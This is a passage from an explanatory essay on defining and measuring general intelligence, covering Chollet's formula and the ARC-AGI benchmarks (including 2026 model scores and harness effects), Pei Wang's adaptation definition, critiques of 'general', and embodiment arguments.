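One of his examples shows why a program that fits the training data may still fail on new data. The task is to label numbers as true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and the shortest rule that fits is to label only positive numbers true. The rule fails in the evaluation, where −0.1 is true. A longer program that stores both training examples and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly.

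A developer who foresees the evaluation could build the missing part of the solution into the system. Chollet's overall measure therefore uses a stricter, "developer-aware" version of generalization difficulty, K(S | T, I₀) / K(S), where I₀ is the system before training. It counts only what neither the training solution nor the developer supplied. He then defines two more quantities:

- Priors (P): the share of S that the untrained system already contains, or [K(S) − K(S | I₀)] / K(S)
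- Experience (E): the relevant new information that the system receives at each step of training, added up and divided by K(S)

Information counts as new until the system has absorbed it, so a slow learner that has to see the same thing ten times pays for it ten times. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task costs almost nothing. The intelligence of the system is then

I = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected GD / (P + E)]

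Here "value" is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and "skill" is the standard the system must reach. The expectation covers all the ways training might go, and a run in which the system never reaches the standard counts as zero.

Suppose three systems learn a new card game, and the shortest program that plays it well enough is 1,000 bits long. All three reach the standard every time, so they differ only in the last part of the formula. Systems A and B both start with 100 relevant bits. Training supplies another 400, which leaves 500 that they can get only by generalizing. A needs to see everything only once, while B needs to see it twice, which doubles its experience. System C's developers already know the game and build in 900 bits. Training supplies another 50, which leaves 50 to get by generalizing.

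| System | GD | Priors | Experience | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A and B end up playing equally well, but A is almost twice as intelligent at this game because it needed half the practice. C reaches the same level with hardly any practice, but it scores close to zero because its built-in knowledge both raises P and lowers GD.

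Under Chollet's definition, a machine built with the ability to do every human job would have almost no intelligence, because it would have almost nothing left to learn, yet it would easily qualify as an AGI under OpenAI's charter. Chollet accepts that a system scores poorly on any task it could already do when it was built. But he argues that the world is too unpredictable for developers to prepare a machine for everything, so a machine that could cope with every job would have to be a good learner. He also presents his definition as a guide for research, not as the only correct one.

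### Core knowledge and a sample puzzle

Nobody can calculate GD, P or E, because all three depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), controls for the same factors by simpler means.

For priors, it assumes only knowledge that every test-taker should already have. A test that used English words or chess pieces would favour anyone who had studied them. Chollet instead relies on core knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology about what people know innately:

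- Objects: things hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by contact
- Agents: some things have goals and pursue them efficiently
- Number: one can compare, add and subtract small quantities
- Geometry: things have distances and directions, and can be inside or outside one another

Many other animals seem to share this core knowledge. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled exactly what is innate and that his puzzles may not capture it well. People also bring more than core knowledge to the test, since most adults have spent years looking at diagrams and screens.

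A typical puzzle has about three examples, each a pair of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair shows a red shape apart from a blue one, and the second shows the red shape moved until it touches the blue one. The test-taker then sees a new grid and has to choose the height and width of the grid that should follow, then draw it. The test-taker has three attempts, and an answer with even one wrong cell is wrong. Most people see immediately that the red shape moves to the blue one, which requires ideas about objects and contact but no schooling.

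Giving everyone the same few examples controls for experience. To address generalization difficulty, Chollet made every puzzle different and kept 200 of the 1,000 private, so developers could not prepare their systems for them. He admitted that this does not measure how much generalization a puzzle requires, and hoped to estimate that later from how well people did on it.

### How AI overtook the first two versions

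When Chollet released the puzzles, he thought no existing machine learning method could make real progress on them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its latest test, describes how AI systems have done since the release. In 2020 the best of 913 teams in a public competition solved about 20% by having a computer try huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger did not help much. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% through test-time training, in which a network keeps learning from the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. Late that year OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, made a further breakthrough. Both improvements came from letting systems adapt during the test, which supports Chollet's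 view of what the test measures.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids but combines several rules in one puzzle, so the average time people need rises from about 30 seconds to about 300 seconds. ARC Prize included only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. By December 2025, the winning competition entry had reached 24%, and ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four competition entries passed 85% on the private puzzles. The winner, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% without an internet connection.

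*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open-source language model and four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model write programs that transform the grids, test the programs on the examples and revise them. Chollet suggested in 2019 that a successful solver might work this way. In his terms, the model and its harness are the intelligent system, and each program they write is a skill program.

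Some of the progress may have come from practice instead of better learning. A developer can have a model generate ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. This can work even if no private puzzle leaks, because the model has trained on so many similar ones that it has little left to generalize. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this has happened, perhaps unintentionally. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

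### ARC-AGI-3 and action efficiency

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games come with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. Each new level requires the player to combine lessons from earlier ones.

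The designers again allowed only core knowledge, and excluded letters, pictures of keys and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different, they asked whether one program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test is a rough but practical substitute for comparing the games' Kolmogorov complexity.

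ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, though a typical person would not complete them all.

The score depends on action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs on first meeting a game. Exploring costs actions, so someone who tries every button at random does badly even if she eventually wins. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the one in the middle as the human baseline. Because people who failed the level are left out of the ranking, this is a higher standard than the average participant. If the baseline is h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for the level is

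(h / a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and the gain from beating the baseline is capped.

Action counts are a reasonable substitute for Chollet's E, since each action yields a little more experience of the game. But a system may think for an hour between moves, or simulate thousands of possibilities, without adding to the count. Action efficiency therefore measures how much a system learns from what it sees, but not how much computation the learning takes.

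### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

ARC Prize's standard harness sends the model the current state of the game and the notes the model wrote on earlier turns. The model loses its hidden reasoning after every move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that they tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

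ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for six settings of how much the model reasons before each move. The scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning turned off, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so much of its benefit probably comes from a better record of the game so far, and not only from preserving hidden reasoning.

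The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in discounting the higher score because of the gap. Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness was already more than a hundred times GPT-5.5's score four months earlier. The adapter also contains no advice about the games. It lets the model remember what it was just thinking, as every human player can. The higher score is arguably fairer for comparisons with people, while the lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, since all of them face the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both.

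| System | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from Faisal's report on the year's results. Frieder's open-source system keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses for each game. It reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics processor.

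Results from other harnesses should be treated with more caution. ARC Prize found that one from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that the harness suited particular games. Strands Agents says that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. Such a figure means little unless the games were private, because a program that ARC Prize released gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made.

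In a run with the adapter that scored 98.6%, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because a machine might solve a game only after much more exploration. Astra kept notes in an improvised shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its plans.

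Astra was less efficient with money. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid human participants about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. It estimated that electricity equal to the energy a participant's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Chollet noted in 2019 that one could define efficiency in terms of computation, time or energy instead of information, and Astra has matched people on only one of these measures.

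### What a near-perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize had said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is one. This position follows from the definition. If AGI is the ability to learn any skill that a person can, failure to learn one skill that people learn easily is enough to rule a system out, while success at one kind of task is only weak evidence that it is an AGI. Low scores on a fair test are therefore much more informative than high ones. The low scores of early 2026 still need some caution, because they were partly due to the standard harness.

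The obvious objection to ARC-AGI-3 is that it covers only one family of puzzles, all short games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize acknowledges that the test does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In 2019, Chollet thought that a program that solved his original puzzles as well as people do might be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, because people's results on similar tests predict how well they do at many other tasks. He called the idea highly speculative and said it might fail as Newell's hopes for chess had.

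So far, the evidence is mixed on whether success on ARC carries over to other work. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks the same abilities, such as planning and exploration, underlie both ARC-AGI-3 results and AI's recent mathematical proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed every game, and Fable 5.2, which leads with the standard harness, both failed in November to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Solving unfamiliar games evidently does not guarantee reliable work. Finding out what it does predict would require the kind of study Chollet recommended in 2019, which compares ARC scores with results on many real tasks.

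The games are also short. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and nobody checked whether players still remembered the rules a week later. Many human skills, such as nursing or playing the violin, take years to acquire and then last for decades. Chollet's formula assumes for simplicity that a system starts each task with a blank memory, although he says one could extend it to lifelong learning. A system that learned every game at human speed but forgot each one afterwards could get full marks on ARC-AGI-3 and still be unable to learn a profession.

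### The cost of training

Another criticism is that action efficiency counts only a system's experience during the test. A language model may already have trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and perhaps on many games. If so, it could need fewer actions than a beginner because of that training rather than because it learns more efficiently.

This is a good objection to the test but not to Chollet's formula, which includes relevant knowledge from earlier training in P. He also wrote that a test based on core knowledge should not be used for systems with more extensive priors. By that standard, the comparison between Astra and people may not be valid.

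Defenders of the comparison have two reasonable replies. The first is that people are not beginners either, since an adult test-taker has decades of experience and inherits the results of evolution. Chollet argues that evolution can pass on only a little information, which would weaken this reply. The second and better reply is that the formula penalizes only relevant knowledge. Reading a billion web pages about cooking and law gives a model no head start in a game with no words and unfamiliar rules. The strength of this reply depends on whether Astra practised on similar games, which outsiders cannot check. ARC Prize made the private games differ from the public ones to limit the benefit of such practice, but some benefit remains possible.

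Another way to account for training is to limit it. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network trained from scratch only on ARC puzzles, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2's. Vakde considers ARC unsaturated as a test of data efficiency if language models and systems that rely on large amounts of artificial data are excluded. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, go further and use no neural network. Their program searches for short rules using hand-built core knowledge, and solves 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each.

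Leading language models score far higher, but it is unclear which systems are more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because a low score from almost no data could reflect more efficient learning than a high score from a vast amount. A leaderboard that fixed the amount of training data would come closer to his definition than current ones, although it would exclude most of the systems people want to know about.

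### The planned successor

ARC Prize intends to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027. Faisal says it will test the "invention gap", meaning the ability to come up with new ideas instead of applying existing ones. This would partly address the complaint about closed games with definite goals, but would make a human baseline harder to set. Every earlier version consists of tasks that some untrained members of the public could solve within minutes, whereas few people can invent anything important in a few hours. If the new test compares AI with exceptional inventors, failing it will not show that a system learns less efficiently than an ordinary person.

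Chollet's 2019 paper also describes a test that would keep the ordinary human standard. An examiner would take a system that had mastered one game and measure how much practice it needed to master several altered versions that its developers had never seen. Averaged over many games, the result would measure skill-acquisition efficiency more directly than a score on any single family of puzzles.

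## Adaptation definitions: coping with the unfamiliar on limited resources

ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's actions but not the computation behind them. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes limits on time and memory part of the definition of intelligence. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity of a system "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

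### Three conditions and a lookup table

"Insufficient" means that the system doesn't know a perfect procedure for its problems, or can't afford the time to follow one. Wang breaks this down into three conditions:

- Finite: the system's speed and memory are roughly constant, so it has to decide how to use them.
- Real-time: new tasks can arrive at any moment, including when the system is busy, and a late answer may be worthless.
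- Open: nobody restricts what the tasks are about, as long as they come in a form the system can take in. New information may contradict what it already believes.

A nurse in an emergency department works under all three conditions. Her attention is limited, patients arrive while she is treating others, and some have symptoms she has never seen. She does the best she can with what she knows, and she learns a little from each case.

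A program that looks up stored answers may be quick and fit in a small memory, but it isn't open, because it can't answer a question missing from its table, even when the question comes up again. It also doesn't have to decide how to use its resources, since every lookup uses about the same amount. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which people call instinct in animals and computation in machines.

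Wang judges whether a system has enough knowledge and time by its situation when it starts work, before it has found a solution. This is his reply to the objection that a system that solves a problem must have had enough of both.

He also restricts "adaptation" to what happens within the life of one system, which excludes evolution, and uses the word for the attempt rather than the result. A shopkeeper who orders more umbrellas after three wet Junes has adapted, even if the fourth June is dry. An intelligent system can therefore do worse than an unintelligent one. A fixed procedure is usually simpler and more efficient where little changes, and neither works where everything changes unpredictably, so intelligence has the advantage only between these extremes.

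Wang's program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), starts with general rules of inference and almost no skills. It rates each belief by the evidence so far, divides its processing time among tasks by priority, and discards some information to save space. Because its memory keeps changing, it may give different answers to the same question at different times.

### What to copy from the mind

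Wang thinks every definition of AI specifies a way a machine should resemble a person. He sorts these definitions into five kinds.

| Kind | What the machine has in common with people | Example | Wang's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The organization of the brain | Detailed brain simulation | Excludes minds that work on other hardware |
| Behaviour | Outward conduct | The Turing test | An intelligent alien would fail |
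| Capability | The problems it can solve | Nilsson's employment test | Doesn't explain why these problems need intelligence and others don't |
| Function | Faculties such as learning and planning | The chapters of most AI textbooks | Researchers develop the faculties separately and then can't fit them together |
| Principle | A general rule linking experience to behaviour | Hutter's AIXI, and Wang's own definition | Many researchers doubt that so neat a rule exists |

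"Levels of AGI" and OpenAI's charter define AGI by capability, and DeepMind's ten faculties define it by function. Wang compares the five kinds of definition to views of a mountain that looks like a range from the front and a cliff from the side. He doesn't think they are parts of a whole that researchers will eventually put together. Building a machine to satisfy one definition may bring researchers no closer to satisfying another.

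To choose between definitions of intelligence, Wang borrows four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had used to define probability. A good definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. Wang thinks capability definitions fit ordinary usage badly, because people don't usually call a program intelligent for trying every possibility, however many problems it solves that way.

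The criteria can't settle which definition is best, because they conflict and, as Wang admits, researchers weigh them differently. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies the same four criteria to six definitions and prefers one based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions.

Wang disagrees most sharply with Legg and Hutter, who also look for a principle. Their ideal agent, AIXI, has unlimited computing power, and they called adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong", since people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or implicit. He is right about tests, but people don't generally consider a mathematician less intelligent because her proof took ten years.

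### Bees, composers and the need for a threshold

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's paper. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree that solving problems isn't enough for intelligence, but think Wang leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. A "resilient expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either. An example is a bee, which finds its way by landmarks, the sun, polarized light and a record of its own movements. A "fragile genius" does one difficult thing brilliantly but copes badly with everything else, like a composer who writes great symphonies but can't reliably feed herself. Crosby and Shevlin want a definition of intelligence to give more weight to how difficult a system's tasks are and how well it does them.

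Wang's paper already contains an answer to the bee example. The three conditions apply to a system's overall situation, not to every task, and he would attribute evolved skills to instinct. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate part of this answer and imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain. Wang would have to say, oddly, that such an expert doesn't need intelligence. But no store of knowledge covers everything that might happen in a changing world, so the case is more of a problem for Wang's use of the word "intelligence" than for anyone building a machine. The composer is a weaker counterexample, because no known procedure produces an original symphony either.

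Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, points out that Wang needs two and a half pages to explain his short definition, so the definition fails his own test of exactness. The criticism is fair. A spam filter that learns from new messages has limited memory and works in real time, but a reader can't tell from the definition alone how open the filter would have to be to count as intelligent. Stone also prefers a "big tent" in which researchers use many definitions. Wang is closer to this view than Stone suggests, since he writes that no working definition is the correct one and that researchers may choose their own.

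Wang's definition has been only modestly fruitful. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes another system, AERA, whose designers adopted his assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, but it also says he had been "virtually alone" in championing that assumption.

Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang defines intelligence rather than AI. Wang's definition is even further from a definition of AGI. It requires generality, through the condition of openness, but sets no threshold for intelligence. Wang regards intelligence as a matter of degree and grants some of it to animals, so a machine no more intelligent than a mouse could meet his definition.

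### The artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, adds a threshold to Wang's idea by defining an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, work out what causes what, and balance learning new things against using what it already knows.

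Bennett counts both how fast a system adapts, which depends on how many examples it needs, and how much energy it uses as part of adaptability. The leading models still seem energy-inefficient, judging by the cost of GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3.

Bennett objects to Legg and Hutter, and to Chollet, because they treat intelligence as a property of software. A program's success depends on its code, the hardware that runs it, and the environment, which includes the people who judge that success. The same chess program may win on a fast computer and run out of time on a slow one. Bennett calls the idea of a purely software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, and blames it for the reference machine problem in Legg and Hutter's measure.

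Bennett's alternative is to compare whole systems by the tasks they can complete. System A is more adaptable than system B if it can complete every task B can and some others. This is clear, but it leaves most pairs unranked. If both can run chemistry experiments, but only A can keep accounts and only B can translate Greek, neither is more adaptable. The same is true of most pairs of human scientists. "At least as generally as a human scientist" must therefore mean something looser, such as adapting to a comparable variety of tasks, but Bennett doesn't define it.

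Bennett is more specific about how to build such a system. He prefers the "weakest" rule, meaning the one that excludes the least while still meeting the requirements, to the simplest rule that fits the data, which researchers usually prefer. In experiments with binary arithmetic, a much simpler task than running a laboratory, choosing weak rules improved the rate of generalization by 110–500% compared with choosing simple ones.

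Bennett also wrote that models which rely on scale, such as GPT-4, struggle with novelty "and always will". He put reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 in a separate class of hybrids, which he expected to do better, so Astra's success in unfamiliar games doesn't refute him. But it does mean his warning applies to fewer of the systems now in use.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to drop the word "general" altogether. One of the co-authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

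1. Human intelligence is specialized. People are good at what mattered for survival and cannot see their own blind spots.
2. A definition that takes people as the standard of generality is therefore inconsistent.
3. A definition that requires true generality, over every task a computer could do, is not feasible with finite resources.
4. A definition based on performing tasks is impossible to assess, because the list of tasks never ends.
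5. The goal should therefore be fast adaptation to tasks that matter.

They call this goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

To support the first premise, they ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess. He is superb compared with other people, but it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. Chollet gives a neater example. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding a long one, while the two problems are equally hard for a computer that compares every possible route. People seem to bring assumptions to the task that suit someone who has to walk the route and so wants a short one.

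### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues support the third premise with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is about methods of searching for the best solution to a problem, but the same reasoning applies to learning.

Suppose each of three boxes contains either a red or a blue ball, which allows eight arrangements. A learner opens the first two boxes and guesses the colour in the third. Anna always guesses the colour she saw in the second box, and Ben always guesses the other colour. Each is right in four of the eight arrangements. Anyone using any other rule would also be right in four, because each pair of colours in the first two boxes occurs once with red in the third and once with blue.

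Now suppose the boxes come from a factory that uses a single colour for nine sets out of ten and fills the rest at random. Anna is right 95% of the time and Ben 5%. She is no cleverer than before, but her assumption now matches how the boxes are filled.

The theorem shows that no learner can outperform the others without assumptions about the problems it will meet, but it doesn't show that a learner with good assumptions must be narrow. It gives equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all of those have no pattern to find. The problems of cookery and engineering do have patterns, and they share some of them. In both, causes come before effects and most things change little from one minute to the next. A learner that relies on such regularities can outperform its rivals at many tasks at once.

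It therefore has little bearing on the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject as infeasible. Legg and Hutter don't weight environments equally, and Morris and colleagues ask for competence in most of the cognitive tasks that people do, which are a tiny and highly patterned part of all possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. This argument about resources doesn't depend on the theorem, but it works only if learning one task doesn't help with the next, and they accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. Such training can also hurt when the tasks compete for the model's capacity, and a protein-folding specialist such as AlphaFold may well stay ahead of a system that must also handle unrelated tasks such as folding laundry. But they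 allow that a broad system might catch up by sending each task to a specialized part of itself, and it would still be one general system under a capability definition.

### General over what?

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men hold that the human brain is general in that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people never have enough of these, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

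They are right about real people, but Hassabis doesn't need the claim about unlimited time. In ordinary use, "general" is relative to some range. A general hospital, for example, treats most illnesses but does nothing outside medicine. Chollet follows this usage when he describes human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense", though Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms. The second premise is therefore false, even though the first is true. Their argument is still a useful warning that a definition should state its range, and that the human range leaves out valuable abilities, such as finding patterns in thousands of variables at once.

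SAI also relies on the human standard. A system that can learn to beat people at everything they do has at least the range that most definitions of AGI require. Chollet distinguishes a learner from the skills it produces. Goldfeder and colleagues want the skills to be specialized, but the learner that acquires them would have to be very general.

Speed of adaptation has the same problem they find in performance, because an evaluator still has to choose which tasks the system should learn from an endless list. They limit the list to tasks with "utility" but leave others to define the term. They also don't specify a unit of speed, such as moves or hours, and unlike Chollet, they don't adjust for prior knowledge.

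### What a test would involve

To test a system against Wang's conditions, an evaluator could fix its budget of memory, computing time and energy, then give it unfamiliar tasks at unpredictable moments, each with a deadline. The evaluator would occasionally repeat earlier tasks to check what the system had retained. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), a conceptual design that builds on Wang's definition, stresses that nobody should specify the content of the tasks before developers have finished the system.

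An average score can favour the less adaptable system if the test is short. Suppose that two systems answer questions at a help desk. One is right 80% of the time every week. The other is right 40% of the time in its first week and improves by ten points a week until it reaches 90%. Over ten weeks the fixed system has the better average, 80% to 75%. Over twenty weeks the learner is ahead, with 82.5%. The learner is more adaptable throughout, so the evaluator should publish the weekly scores as well as the average.

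Few such tests exist, partly because they take a long time and the tasks stop being unfamiliar once they are public. They also need more than one run, because a system whose memory keeps changing will give different results each time. Crosby and Shevlin also observed that AI researchers tend to prefer tasks with clear conditions for success. They mentioned the Animal-AI Environment, a 2019 platform for testing AI on animal-like cognition, as a first step toward testing systems in finite, open and real-time settings.

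Measurement also raises conceptual problems. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that one can sometimes compare things without being able to measure them, because some pairs have no ranking or because there is no natural unit. Bennett's ranking by tasks leaves some pairs unranked. Wang's own definition is difficult to measure for another reason, since he counts a sensible attempt to adapt even when it fails, and a score records only the outcome.

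### Continual learning

A system that adapts has to keep what it learns. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills throughout a system's working life without losing old ones. Neural networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on something new overwrites what they learned before. Wang thought in 2019 that deep learning was poorly suited to learning in real time from data that arrives piece by piece.

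In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that current models still depend on people to adapt them. Someone writes a prompt, retrains the model on new examples, or decides which documents it should retrieve, so the human "has been moved, not removed". Kriuk offers no measurements. Treating every prompt as a human adjustment is also too strict, since even an expert contractor needs a brief. Kriuk also objects that a large language model can't turn into a decision tree when one would suit the problem better, but a model can write a decision tree as a program and run it, much as the best ARC solvers write programs for their puzzles.

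The evidence from 2026 is stronger for adaptation over short periods than over long ones. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can learn the rules of a short game as it plays, but not that it could learn a job over months. For longer periods, developers mostly rely on software that saves notes outside the model and retrieves them later, the kind that Akinrele and colleagues surveyed.

Wang's definition gives no reason to dismiss such notes. In NARS, the inference rules stay mostly fixed, and the system stores nearly everything it learns in a memory it can revise. A language model with frozen weights and editable notes has a similar division. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) prefers a more demanding idea, in which an intelligent system can transform itself into something beyond what it was, and observes that Wang's definition doesn't require this.

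Wang requires experience to change how the system handles later tasks, including tasks not covered in its notes. A nurse who has misread one unusual rash becomes more careful with the next, even if it looks different. An evaluator could test a machine for this effect by giving it several months of varied work, letting it keep its notes, and checking whether it then handles new kinds of problem better than a fresh copy does.

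## Embodiment: whether general intelligence needs a body

An emergency nurse who meets an unfamiliar rash also has to find a vein, turn a heavy patient and feel for swelling. Adaptation definitions have little to say about that side of her work, and a language model with a file of notes can do none of it. Some researchers conclude that an AGI needs a body, but they mean at least three different things by this:

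- The scope claim: an AGI must be able to do physical tasks as well as mental ones.
- The causal claim: a system can become generally intelligent only by acting in the world.
- The meaning claim: words mean nothing to a system that has no way of connecting them with things through sensing and acting.

These claims are independent. Suppose engineers raise a robot for ten years among pots, stairs and people, then copy its software to a server and scrap the body. The copy has the history that the causal claim requires, and it learned its words by handling objects, but it can no longer do physical tasks such as boiling an egg. Only the scope claim gives a clear reason to say it is no longer an AGI.

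### Coffee, kitchens and degrees

The coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, comes from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. The argument from such tests to the scope claim is short:

1. An AGI should be able to do whatever ordinary people can do.
2. Ordinary people can make coffee in a strange kitchen.
3. Making coffee requires moving things.
4. An AGI must therefore be able to control a body.

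The conclusion follows, so the dispute is about the first premise. Legg's definition rejects it by asking only for cognitive tasks.

Much of the difficulty comes from the house being unfamiliar. A vending machine can make coffee, but it could not adapt to a kitchen where the filters have run out and the beans are in the freezer. Adapting is largely cognitive work, so an evaluator could test it without a robot by giving a system a live camera feed and a helper who does only what it tells her. A system that passed with the helper but failed with a robot would understand kitchens but lack dexterity.

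Goertzel's robot student test depends less on a body. An online mathematics student needs hands only to type, but a dentistry student needs them all day, so the test supports the scope claim only for some degrees.

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, which Morris and colleagues list as understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Only the cooking needs a body. Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would not manage three of the five by 2029, so a system with no body could have won the bet for Musk. Marcus also co-authored the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out motor skills, and neither the bet nor the score suggests that he thinks an AGI has to be able to cook.

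Other researchers include physical tasks in the definition. In *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025), Yequan Wang and Aixin Sun propose five levels, from single-task robots to all-purpose robots. The scale is useful for comparing robots, but it would leave out a system that could do every office job but had no robot body.

### Reasons for leaving physical tasks out

Morris and colleagues observe that most definitions cover only non-physical tasks and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind their other abilities. Because of this lag, a system would meet a purely cognitive definition sooner, but that is a poor reason to exclude physical abilities from the definition. Morris and colleagues also doubt that OpenAI's charter was meant to cover physical work, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can close a division for many reasons.

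Hendrycks and colleagues give a better reason, which is that they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A surgeon who breaks her wrist is no less intelligent, and a robot with a weak motor may have excellent software.

This reason justifies ignoring the hardware but not the skill of using it. A concert pianist and a beginner may have equally good hands and differ mostly in their brains. The cerebellum, which handles much of the coordination of movement, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. CHC theory itself tentatively includes touch and control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves test some of these abilities, including reaction time, keeping a beat and moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately.

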